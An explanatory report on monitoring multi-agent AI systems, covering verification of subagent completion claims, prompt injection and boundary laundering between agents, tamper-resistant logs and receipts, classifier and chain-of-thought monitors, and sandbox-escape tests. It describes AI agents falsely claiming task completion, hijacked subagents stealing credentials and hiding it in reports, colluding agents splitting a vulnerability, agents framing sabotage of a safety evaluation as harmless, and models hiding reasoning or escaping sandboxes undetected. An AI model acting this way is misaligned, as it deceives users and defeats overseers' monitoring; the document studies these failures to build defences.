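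*VeriCUA* (2026), a system for checking agents that operate computers, treats an agent's completion message as an assertion. The message can guide further inspection, but the system marks a requirement as met only if it has evidence of the actual state, such as a file read or a database query. If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, the requirement stays "unknown". A planner could treat a subagent's report the same way.

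### Reading the model's internal state

Another approach is to examine the subagent's *hidden states*, the lists of thousands of numbers that each layer of a language model uses to represent each token it reads. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether hidden states reveal that an agent is about to give one kind of unfaithful report, in which it says or strongly implies that it completed the task as required when it didn't.

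The MCAIR system takes the hidden state at the end of the input for each step of a run. It joins the state from the first step, a weighted average of the two or three most recent steps, and the current state. A *probe*, here a simple statistical classifier, turns the combined list into a risk score between 0 and 1. The researchers trained a separate probe for each of three open models, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B. The data contained 3,210 runs, 940 of which ended in a false claim of completion. The researchers produced the failures deliberately, for example with broken file readers or downloads that didn't exist.

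The probes reached AUCs between 0.91 and 0.93. The best results from two language models acting as judges, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, were between 0.83 and 0.84, and some of these were achieved with access to the full record. A newer model might close the gap. The probes' risk scores also rose before the agent wrote its final report, which leaves time to intervene.

When the score exceeds 0.5, MCAIR prompts the agent to review what it obtained and correct its account. The table shows how often the agents claimed to have completed tasks that they could not complete.

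| Model and instructions | Without MCAIR | With MCAIR |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Qwen3-8B, told not to give up | 80.9% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, neutral | 73.6% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, told to report limitations | 33.1% | 9.8% |
| Gemma3-12B, told not to give up | 57.9% | 18.4% |
| Gemma3-12B, neutral | 57.9% | 19.3% |
| Gemma3-12B, told to report limitations | 37.7% | 14.0% |

The average reduction is 40.6 percentage points. But the researchers tested correction only on impossible tasks, so they didn't measure how often it makes an agent withdraw a true claim. This matters because about a quarter of the probes' alarms were false.

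The probes may also need new training data for new kinds of work. On web-research tasks left out of its training, the Qwen3-8B probe scored 0.498, no better than chance. A small set of labelled examples from those tasks raised the score to 0.842. The researchers did not test agents trained to evade the probe.

MCAIR needs access to a model's hidden states. Companies that run their own open models have this access, but developers who use a closed model through its provider do not, unless the provider exposes the hidden states. Any planner can include the instruction to report limitations in an assignment, since it does not require this access. Compared with neutral instructions, it cut false claims by more than half for Qwen3-8B and by about a third for Gemma3-12B.

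## What if the subagent or its reporting channel is compromised?

Instructing a subagent to report limitations works only if it obeys the planner. A hijacked subagent follows the instructions planted in what it read, and these can also dictate its report. In the web-page example, the page could tell the subagent to steal the passwords and then write the same report an honest subagent would, so the report isn't independent evidence of what happened.

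Asking the subagent for more detail doesn't help either. The planner could demand a list of every file the subagent opened, or resume the finished subagent and question it, but the same hijacked model would write the list and the answers. Two checks that each miss 10% of thefts would together miss only 1% if they failed independently. But if both rely on the subagent's reports, a lie that gets past one also gets past the other, and the planner still misses 10%.

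### Moving one record out of the subagent's reach

A planner that sees k, the credential read, can tell the hijacked run r k x w d from the permitted run r x w d, as long as nobody tampers with the record of k. If the subagent keeps that record, it can leave the entry out.

| Who keeps the record | Record after r x w d | Record after r k x w d | Can the planner rely on it to reveal the read? |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
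| The subagent | r x w d | r x w d, if the subagent omits k | No |
| Software that the subagent can't edit | r x w d | r k x w d | Yes |

Because the software opened the file for the subagent, it can record that it did, without understanding the page or recognising an attack. The model can't edit that record, so planted text can't change it, even if the text changes the model's report.

The subagent must not be able to alter the record afterwards. A transcript on disk offers no more protection than the subagent's own report if the subagent can edit the file from a shell.

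### Observations that an attacker can alter

Control theorists study the same problem as an attack on a system's sensors. *CA-Observability of Discrete Event Systems under Cyber Attacks* (Zheng, Shu and Lin, 2026) models the attack by listing, for each vulnerable event, the sequences an attacker can put in its place. The attacker may leave the event alone, delete it, replace it with another, or add a false event after it. A run s can therefore produce any of several observations, and Φ(s) denotes the set of them.

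If the attacker can delete k and do nothing else, then

Φ(r x w d) = {r x w d}

Φ(r k x w d) = {r k x w d, r x w d}

Both sets contain r x w d, so a planner that receives this observation can't rule out a theft.

The ordinary definition of diagnosability compares single observations, and under attack the comparison has to cover whole sets. There must be a number n such that, for every faulty run st with at least n events after the fault and every good run u,

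Φ(st) ∩ Φ(u) = ∅

The supervisor must be able to tell good runs from bad ones after any alteration the attacker can make. Lin, Lafortune and Wang study fault diagnosis under this model of attack in *Diagnosability and Attack Detection for Discrete Event Systems under Sensor Attacks*.

Prevention changes in the same way. Since Φ(r) = {r} and Φ(r k) = {r k, r}, the supervisor can observe r whether or not k occurred. When it observes r, it therefore can't determine whether to permit the request x, just as if it had no record of k.

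What the planner can still conclude depends on which alterations are possible:

| What the attacker can do to the record of k | The planner sees k | The planner doesn't see k |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Nothing | The subagent read the credentials | It didn't |
| Delete it | The subagent read the credentials | Unknown |
| Insert a false one | Unknown | It didn't |
| Delete or insert | Unknown | Unknown |

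A thief wants to delete k, but someone who wants to waste a reviewer's time on false alarms or make the planner throw away good work would insert it.

Wakaiki, Tabuada and Hespanha (2017), in *Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems Under Attacks*, had already considered a supervisor that must enforce a rule without knowing which of several attackers is corrupting its observations. Zheng and colleagues build on their own earlier theorem that a supervisor can enforce a rule under attack exactly when the rule is *CA-controllable* and *CA-observable*. These are stricter versions of the two conditions in the classical theory.

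CA-observability is harder to work with than ordinary observability. Zheng and colleagues test for it with a model that pairs the system's true state with the supervisor's estimate, which is a set of possible states. The number of such sets grows exponentially with the number of states, as in the older test for diagnosability. Under attack, a rule may also have no smallest observable rule that contains it, whereas in the classical theory one always exists.

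Attackers can also delay records. *Robust decentralized diagnosability of networked discrete event systems* models an attacker who floods a channel with fake packets, which delays some observations, destroys others and adds false ones. Records can also arrive late without an attack, and *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems with Delayed Observations* gives conditions under which diagnosis still works. If the software holds x until every earlier record has arrived, as recommended above, an attacker who delays the record of k can stall the task but can't get the passwords out.

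All these guarantees depend on the designer's list of possible alterations. If a subagent may be hijacked, the list for its text is safe only if it includes every possible message. A bad run can then produce the same report as a good one, so the planner can never be certain from the report alone that a run was good. For other records, the list depends on who can access them.

### Who could falsify each record?

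| Record | Who could falsify it | What it misses |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The subagent's text | The subagent, and through it whoever planted the instructions | Anything the subagent leaves out |
| The tool-call log | Anyone who controls the agent software or can edit the log | What happens inside a program that a tool call starts |
| Operating-system records | Anyone with administrator control of the machine | Why the subagent did something |
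| The receiving service's records | The service | Local actions, and requests to services that keep no such records |
| A signed execution trace | Anyone who controls the component that signs it | Events that the component never sees |

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, distinguishes two ways of capturing a log. Developers can build logging into the agent's framework, where it has direct access to agent-specific information, or intercept what crosses a boundary, such as a call to a tool, gateway or operating system. The survey warns that a detailed log isn't necessarily sufficient evidence.

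Even a tool-call log that nobody has tampered with can miss the credential read, for example. If the subagent runs a build script that opens the credentials file, the log shows only the command "run the build script", while the operating system records the file being opened.

Operating-system records show an agent's actions but not its intent. *AgentSight (2025)*, a paper on a system-level tracing tool, describes a "semantic gap" between the two. Tools such as LangSmith trace events inside the application but miss what separate programs do. Security tools such as Falco record system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system, but can't distinguish a benign task from a malicious one.

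This gap doesn't matter in the basic example, because the assignment never permits k. It matters if some assignments need the credentials to log in, since honest and hijacked subagents then make the same system call. The earlier rule against any request after a credential read still works, because it doesn't depend on why the subagent opened the file.

### Receipts from the other side

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, argues that current monitoring products collect traces from the agent, its runtime or its operator's infrastructure, so a compromised agent or a dishonest operator could rewrite them. Figuera proposes a protocol called Sello, in which the service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt with a key that neither the agent nor the operator holds. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public log that accepts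 new entries and makes any change to existing ones detectable.

Each receipt records the type of action, the time, whether the action succeeded, and *hashes* of the input and output. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and changing the data almost certainly changes the fingerprint. In the web-page example, the user could compute the hash of the request that should have carried the summary. If it matches the hash in the receipt, the user's service received that request and not one containing passwords.

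A receipt from the user's service doesn't show whether passwords were sent to a different server, and a thief running that server has no reason to issue an honest receipt. But if the network log shows a request and the user's service has no receipt for it, the request either failed or went elsewhere, and the planner should find out which.

Figuera lists further limits. An agent that avoids participating services leaves no receipts. A service can collude with the operator, so the scheme assumes that at least one service the agent calls is honest. Issuing receipts is also voluntary, and Figuera acknowledges that no service currently has a reason to do it.

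### What a signature proves

*InterSAGE (2026)*, a proposed protocol for communication between agents, describes a signed execution trace. A protected component outside the model holds the signing key and signs an entry for every tool call, delegation, message and payment. Each entry includes the hash of the previous entry.

In the hijacked run, the entry for x would contain the hash of the entry for k. If someone later deletes the entry for k, the entry for x no longer matches the one before it. Repairing the chain requires the signing key, because the entry for x and every later entry must be rewritten and signed again. Cutting entries off the end leaves a valid shorter chain, so the planner also needs to know where the trace should end.

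A signature can't show that the component recorded everything. If the component signs only tool calls, it will sign "run the build script" but miss that the script read a credential, just as an unsigned log would.

A genuine record can also be attached to the wrong claim. Suppose yesterday's run was clean, and the planner receives yesterday's signed trace with today's report. Every signature is valid, but the trace contains no evidence about today's run. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by tying each claim to the source passage that supports it, the version of the source, and the ordered steps of the run that produced the claim. A program then checks these links before anyone judges what the claim means.

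Extra records add protection only if no single party can falsify them all. If someone takes over a runtime that produces both a tool-call log and a signed trace, both become unreliable. An operating-system record may remain reliable, and a receipt from an independent service does so even if the attacker controls the whole machine.

### The report as a way in

Besides hiding something, a report can carry planted instructions that attack the planner. Claude Code defends against this with the header and backslashes described earlier. When a run fails, OpenClaw goes further by passing on the failure status without the subagent's reply text.

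Opening the full transcript is still dangerous. OpenClaw's planner fetches transcripts with a tool that doesn't mask credentials and can leave tool-call markup in the messages. A planner that uses this tool to investigate a theft may therefore bring both the planted instructions and the stolen passwords into its own context. It could check for k without either risk by using a small program that searches the log and returns only "yes" or "no".

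A planner may fail to use evidence against a subagent's report. In September 2026 tests reported in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), planners usually kept acting on a risky subagent's response after another subagent had contradicted it. Telling planners to verify before acting helped only when the surrounding software returned enough evidence to check.

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested a defence for a team of six agents that analyse financial documents. Each message carried a signature and a record of the agents that had contributed to it. The success rate of attacks through messages between agents fell from 31% to 2.8%, but attacks through tool outputs still succeeded 43% of the time.

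The 31% baseline comes from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, so it probably overstates the risk for current models. It is also unclear why signatures helped so much. They can stop an outsider from forging a subagent's message, but a hijacked subagent can still sign its own output, and one of the attacks in the test came from a hijacked subagent. To protect the planner from such attacks, the system has to track where a message's content came from as well as who sent it.

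### Safe alone but not together

CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection, tracks the source of content inside a single agent. It splits the agent into two language models. The *privileged* model sees the user's request but not the data, and writes a short program that fixes which tools the agent may call and in what order. The *quarantined* model reads untrusted data, for example to summarise it, but can't call tools with special permissions. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its *provenance*. An instruction planted in the data can't add a step to the program, though it can still corrupt a summary.

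In October 2026, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, showed that this protection can fail when several CaMeL agents work together. They asked a planner to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie on Slack, and placed an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. Three agents took part, all of them protected by CaMeL and running on GPT-5.2:

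1. A database agent fetched the records. Its privileged model never saw them, so its program didn't change.
2. The planner had its quarantined model summarise the records. Its program didn't change either.
3. The planner's program inserted the summary into a written request to a notification agent. That agent treats the planner as its user, so its privileged model read the whole request as trusted instructions and added a step that emailed the data to the outside address.

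No agent broke its own rules. The planner received the text as data, but the notification agent received it as an instruction, a failure that Peters-Gill and colleagues call *boundary laundering*. They also prove that if a team has more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will lead an agent to put that data into another agent's instructions. The proof assumes that agents can pass tool results to one another in the ordinary way.

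### A separate channel for data

The remedy, *multi-CaMeL*, splits each delegation into a message that holds the instructions and a set of named variables that hold the data. In the example, the notification agent would receive an instruction to send Julie the provided content, along with a variable holding the summary. The agent's privileged model writes a program that uses the variable without seeing its contents.

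Provenance labels make this separation enforceable. The interpreter tracks which values depend on tool outputs and keeps them out of the message, whatever the planner's model writes. The labels also stay attached to the variables, so an agent further down can still apply a rule such as "don't email private data to this recipient". The researchers left such rules out of their tests.

The study divided the tools in AgentDojo, an existing benchmark, among teams of two to four subagents under a planner, then measured how often attacks succeeded. Each model was tested against 949 attacks in each arrangement.

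| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Protecting each agent separately stopped all but 0.2% of attacks, or about nine of 4,745 attempts. The successful attacks were all on two older models and all used boundary laundering. The structural guarantee is a stronger reason to use multi-CaMeL than these numbers are, because an attacker who knows about the gap could target it. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, but the benchmark's attacks don't adapt to their target, so this result doesn't show that the model is immune.

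The loss in usefulness is considerable, and most of it comes from CaMeL itself. On 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of multi-step professional work, using CaMeL in each agent reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. CaMeL's privileged model has to write its program before seeing any data, and stronger models seem to do this better.

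Attackers keep some influence even under multi-CaMeL. If a program is written to book the hotel if the page lists a price below $100, an attacker who controls the page can choose the price. The attacker can also make a summary false. The planner can learn from the labels that the content came from an untrusted page, but not whether it is true.

### Revising a plan without reading the report

CaMeL sets an agent's program in advance, but planners often have to change their plans when a subagent fails, and to do so they need to know what went wrong. A malicious subagent can use its explanation to steer the new plan. For example, a coding agent might report that its work failed and that the planner should first run a certain script, which is part of the attack.

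In *Kaer* (November 2026), Mallick, Rose and colleagues replace the failed subagent's explanation with a choice from a fixed list of failure conditions. The planner then receives a prewritten template that names the problem and suggests permitted repairs. No other text from the subagent reaches the planner. If the list had 16 conditions, a malicious subagent could send the planner only one of 16 messages, rather than any sentence it liked.

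Kaer also limits the repair. The planner builds a new plan from a fixed set of operations and can change only unfinished subtasks. Before anything runs, a check confirms that every subtask uses only capabilities the user authorised and that its output goes only to agents allowed to receive it. During the work, a gateway blocks calls to tools or models outside the current subtask's permissions. In the web-page example, the gateway would stop k if the subtask had no permission to read files, but not if it had permission to read any file.

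Mallick and colleagues used attacks on the replanning step to compare Kaer with Magentic-One, a planner-based system without such defences, and ControlValve, which fixes the permitted agents and communication paths before work starts.

| System | Attacks blocked, GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks blocked, GPT-5.6 Terra |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Magentic-One | 35.0% | 47.8% |
| ControlValve | 69.8% | 80.4% |
| Kaer | 92.3% | 88.0% |

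Without an attack, Kaer completed 64.3% of tasks on Sol and 65.7% on Terra, compared with 54.3% and 34.3% for ControlValve. But Mallick and colleagues report that the fixed templates made some tasks harder to complete.

Most of the successful attacks came through unverified outputs. A malicious subagent can claim success while returning a false or harmful result, and without a reported failure, nothing triggers Kaer's basic design to revise the plan. Kaer also doesn't defend against a subagent misusing permissions it legitimately holds, such as by deleting data it is allowed to change.

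Mallick and colleagues added a language model to catch false claims of success. It checks each output and can trigger a new plan. With this checker, the share of blocked attacks rose from about 87% to 96.8% on both models. The checker has to read the text that Kaer keeps from the planner, so a malicious subagent can try to influence the checker instead.

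## Which parts of the record should a monitor read?

An attacker can try to influence other monitors besides Kaer's output checker, because the record of a run mixes text from several writers and the attacker may control some of them. A designer can limit the risk by choosing which parts of the record the monitor reads, but leaving out any part also removes evidence.

The table applies this to the web-page example.

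| Part of the record | What it reveals | What it can do to the monitor |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The user's request | Whether the user permitted a post, and to which address | Little, unless the user pasted in text from elsewhere |
| The planner's assignment | What the planner told the subagent to do | Make a task look authorised when the user never asked for it |
| Tool calls | The credential read and the outgoing request | Mislead through comments, names or disguised data |
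| Tool outputs | The planted instruction, and what each call returned | Give the monitor instructions from the attacker |
| The subagent's messages | How the subagent explains its actions | Persuade the monitor that a harmful action is fine |
| The subagent's written reasoning | What the subagent intends, sometimes before it acts | Persuade the monitor, or reassure it by leaving the plan out |

### What Claude Code's classifier reads

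Anthropic built auto mode for Claude Code partly because users accepted 93% of approval prompts and many had stopped paying close attention. In this mode, a classifier (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the March 2026 version) judges risky actions before they run. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's prose, the descriptions the agent attaches to its calls, and all tool outputs.

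Most actions never reach the classifier. The software lets the agent read and search files because this changes nothing, and it allows edits inside the project folder because the user can review them later. The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests and the launch of a subagent. The first stage outputs only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the same material before deciding.

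In the hijacked run r k x w d, the credential read k would therefore pass without review, but the classifier would judge the request x before it went out. Anthropic describes almost the same case, in which a file contains an instruction for the agent to post `.env`, a settings file that often holds secrets, to an outside address. The classifier never reads that instruction and doesn't need to, because the user didn't ask for the post.

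Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user approved the action earlier. It removes tool outputs because planted instructions usually arrive in them. A separate probe scans the outputs and adds a warning to the agent's context if they look like an attack. To succeed, an attacker has to get past the probe and then make the agent produce a tool call that looks harmless to a classifier that never read the attacker's text.

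Removing the outputs also hides where a value came from. Suppose a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123. The classifier can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list of the user's jobs or invented it. Anthropic accepts this limitation, although provenance labels could identify the value's source without including the text of the output.

### Reading more and reading less

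Anthropic also tested the classifier on two other selections from the transcript. When the classifier read the agent's prose and the tool outputs as well, it did worse on a set of overeager actions. Anthropic thinks a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent less room to frame its own conduct. When the classifier read only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions users had plainly asked for. Anthropic gives no figures for either alternative.

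The two selections fail for different reasons. Adding text can't reduce the evidence available to a perfect reader, so the first result reflects the limits of Sonnet 4.6, and a better classifier might overcome them. But no classifier can recover a missing request, because the tool calls for a post can be identical whether or not the user asked for it.

### How often the classifier errs

Anthropic measured two kinds of error, harmless actions that the classifier blocked and dangerous ones that it let through.

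| Test | Number of actions | First stage alone | Both stages |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Blocked harmless calls, from employees' real work | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed overeager actions, from real sessions | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed data leaks, from synthetic attempts | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but roughly triples the misses. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number", but it is also the least precise, because it represents only about nine misses out of 52 actions. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, because it includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later.

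In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (pull request), and the classifier took this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history. The classifier already had both the message and the command, so a longer log wouldn't have fixed this error.

As with the hijacking alarms earlier, most blocks would be false if dangerous actions are rare. If one call in 1,000 is dangerous and the monitor misses 17% of those, then out of 100,000 calls it would correctly block 83 and wrongly block about 400. An agent that makes 200 harmless calls has about a 55% chance of at least one false block. Auto mode therefore lets the agent try another approach after a block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, it stops the agent and asks a person, or ends the process if nobody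 is available.

In August 2026, Anthropic compared auto mode with human reviewers in a coding study of 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The result is strong evidence against relying on routine approval clicks. But the testers weren't working on their own code and had less to lose than a real user, so we can infer less about a careful engineer guarding a production system.

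In a second test from the same announcement, an outside evaluator, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. This result is weaker evidence for the classifier than it appears, because the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks. Without auto mode, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. The attackers had also optimised their text against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

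### Facts from the software

After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding runs, Anthropic strengthened auto mode's classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a repository is public or holds uncommitted work, and rules about which data may go where. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

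This fits the earlier finding that extra text made the classifier worse. The prose contains claims by the agent under review, whereas software can check whether a repository is public without asking the agent. A push command that is routine for a private repository can be a leak for a public one.

### Keeping the user's request

When a planner delegates work, the subagent's context contains the planner's assignment in place of the user's message. Suppose a user asks for a list of old branches and the planner tells a subagent to delete the branches. Every deletion would look authorised to a monitor that reads only the subagent's context.

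The monitor would get the same record if the user had asked for the deletion, but the right decision would be the opposite. A complete log of the subagent's actions doesn't fix this failure of observability, described earlier, so the software has to keep the user's own words and give them to whichever monitor judges authorisation.

Auto mode makes this comparison when a task is delegated, while the classifier can still see the user's messages, and can refuse the delegation. A single check can still let through a vague assignment such as "tidy up the repository", which may later seem to permit a deletion. A monitor that had both the user's request and the assignment at every risky action could catch this. If the subagent delegates again, a monitor that compares the new task only with the planner's assignment will be a further step removed from the user's request.

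The second check runs when the subagent finishes, because a page or file may have hijacked it partway through. The classifier reviews the full history of the subagent's actions before the planner gets the result. If the classifier flags a problem, the software still delivers the result, but with a security warning in front.

A warning preserves good work when the alarm is false, but it also leaves the planner to read a hijacked subagent's text and decide how much to discount it. Planners usually failed to do this in tests by Mao and colleagues, though a warning from the software may influence the planner more than one from another subagent. Anthropic's published error rates cover individual actions, so they don't show how well either handoff check works.

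### One action or the whole history?

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compares two monitors that differ in how much of the record they read. Both run on the small model GPT-5 Nano, give each message or tool call a suspicion score from 0 to 1, and block it if the score is 0.5 or higher. The first monitor reads only the current message or call. The second, called a guardian in the paper, also reads everything the same agent produced earlier.

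The researchers tested both monitors in teams where a planner directs other agents. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

| Attack | No monitor | Current action only | The agent's whole history |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Harmful requests to browser agents (Qwen3-235B) | 36% | 10% | 9% |
| Requests to write malware (GPT-4o) | 11.2% | 0% | 0% |
| One compromised coding agent (GPT-5.4) | 72% | 12% | 12% |
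| Two colluding coding agents (GPT-5.4) | 30% | 30% | 34% |

The longer history made no measurable difference in any row. With only 50 runs in each coding condition, a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. But many of the compromised agent's edits were suspicious on their own, so a monitor could often catch them without any history.

The colluding agents split a vulnerability across two code changes, neither of which creates a vulnerability without the other. In one attack, the first agent moves file-opening code into a new function but leaves out the check that keeps users away from private files, adding a comment that the caller performs this check. The second agent then calls the function without checking.

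A guardian that follows one agent sees only half of this attack, so giving it more of that agent's history doesn't help. To detect the attack, a monitor would have to read both agents' changes together, and ORBIT didn't test a monitor that does this.

The monitors' false alarms disrupted work less than one might expect. The monitor that read single actions wrongly blocked at least one action in 14 of 50 harmless tasks, but the agents tried again and completed about as much work as before. Raising the threshold to 0.9 cut its false blocks from 27 to 3, but the compromised agent then succeeded in 30% of runs instead of 12%. Hagag and colleagues used attack texts that didn't adapt to the defence, so these results probably overstate how well both monitors work.

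### What written reasoning adds

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. A monitor can use it to learn what an action log doesn't show, such as why a subagent opened the credentials file when some assignments require it for a login. If the subagent writes "the page wants me to send these on", the monitor can see the reason before any request goes out.

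OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* argues that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than reading only its actions and outputs. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues behind that article, warns that this advantage may not hold if training changes or models are scaled further.

Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, compared monitors that read an agent's reasoning with monitors that didn't. They gave agents ordinary tasks in realistic software environments, and in some runs added a secret harmful goal, such as installing a hidden administrator account. Their "action-only" monitor also reads tool outputs, which auto mode's classifier does not. Access to the reasoning improved detection when an agent stated its secret goal there and its tool calls contained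 no evidence of it. The paper reports no figures for this comparison.

The monitors still performed well without seeing the agents' reasoning. The best of those chosen by a simple search over prompts and models scored 0.85 to 0.87 on a measure that counts only performance at false-alarm rates below 20%. On this measure, guessing scores 0.1 and a perfect monitor scores 1. But the test left out the roughly 49% of runs in which an agent had a secret goal and didn't achieve it. A completed goal usually leaves traces in the actions, so the test probably understates how much the reasoning would help a monitor detect plans that an agent has not yet carried out.

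An agent's reasoning can also repeat the excuse it gives the user. In a synthetic run from the same study, an agent had to test two models on a set of safety questions. It found 58 repeated prompts, kept the versions rated easier, and told the user that it had made a "Data Quality Improvement". Its written reasoning gave the same innocent explanation. A monitor that saw the reasoning would have read this excuse twice, but the code that kept the easier questions was in the tool call. Storf and colleagues list disclosing a suspicious action but framing it as harmless among the common reasons their monitors failed.

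Reading a model's reasoning is least reliable as a safeguard when that reasoning is a planner's main clue to bad behavior. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail in such cases. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues that even a task that forces a model to reason in writing doesn't guarantee a useful record.

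*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for this kind of monitoring to work. The last is that the monitor catches the harm, which it may fail to do if it is weak or colludes with the agent it watches. If each condition held independently in 90% of cases, all five would hold in only 59%.

These weaknesses suggest that a monitor can raise an alarm when the agent's reasoning is incriminating, but shouldn't cancel an alarm because the reasoning looks innocent. Using two monitors makes this rule easy to enforce, because one can block actions without reading the agent's explanations while the other searches the reasoning for signs of trouble. Anthropic similarly calls the two methods complementary, although auto mode uses only the first.

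### Visible reasoning is becoming a weaker guide

In May 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) judged that existing oversight techniques largely worked, but warned that they depended on properties of current models that might not last, including reasoning in text. By December, its testing indicated that several of these properties were weakening (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Some were weakening faster than AISI had expected, according to the technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

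凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take about six minutes. A subagent with this ability could plan a fairly complicated action without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

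AISI also asked models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they still struggled to do it over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI had earlier found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning, and took this as a sign that they might also be unable to hide their reasoning from monitors. AISI's result makes that finding less reassuring. But the models AISI tested were following explicit instructions, so the test doesn't show how often models leave things out unprompted.

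OpenAI's own evaluations support this. The GPT-6 Astra system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

Reading only actions doesn't avoid the problem. In another AISI experiment, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes (closed environments that limit what an agent can reach) while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of episodes, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its episodes. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off.

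The monitor still caught almost every escape that required the most complex actions. This suggests that developers can improve action monitoring by building the environment so that an agent needs many visible steps to do harm.

### When being watched changes the work

Choosing what to monitor is harder if the choice changes how a subagent behaves. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) showed that an employer can be worse off for seeing an expert's actions, even if the information is free. Prat's expert wants to look able, and an employer who has seen an action can't promise to ignore it when judging the expert, whereas Holmstrom's employer could agree in advance how each signal would affect pay.

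Suppose treatment A is right for 60% of patients and treatment B for the other 40%. Half of all doctors always recognise the right treatment, the other half pick at random, and no doctor knows which group they are in. If all doctors follow their own judgement, they are right 75% of the time on average.

Able doctors choose A in 60% of cases and weak ones in 50%. An employer who sees only the choice will estimate a 55% chance that a doctor is able after A and a 44% chance after B. So a doctor whose judgement favours B looks more able by choosing A, even though B is right in two out of three such cases. If every doctor does this, the success rate drops to 60%, and the employer can no longer learn anything about who is able.

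An employer who sees only whether patients recover doesn't create this incentive, because a doctor then looks best by being right. An employer who sees every choice and every outcome doesn't create it either. In this example, the incentive returns if the employer sees every choice but learns fewer than about 31% of the outcomes. Many planners could be in a similar position, with a detailed log of how a subagent worked but little evidence of whether the result was good.

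Prat's theory, like Holmstrom's, fits a deployed model poorly because a subagent has no career to protect. Still, in the AISI tests, models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether a monitor was present. This supports Prat's premise that observation can change conduct, but it doesn't show that observation makes conduct worse.

Training is closer to Prat's setting, because a model rewarded for looking good can learn to look good. Developers have created these conditions by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that in some training runs for recent OpenAI models, the models that assigned scores could read the trained model's reasoning. Anthropic had made the same mistake. The danger is plausible, but these accidents don't demonstrate it. OpenAI presented evidence that the mistake had not damaged monitorability,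 and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis.

Prat's remedy is for the employer to commit to not looking. Model developers can give up less, since they can use a record to block actions and investigate incidents while keeping it out of the training reward. This only partly protects the reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that a badly specified reward can make reasoning harder to monitor. It also notes that the same model writes both the reasoning and the output that earns the reward, so pressure on one may affect the other.

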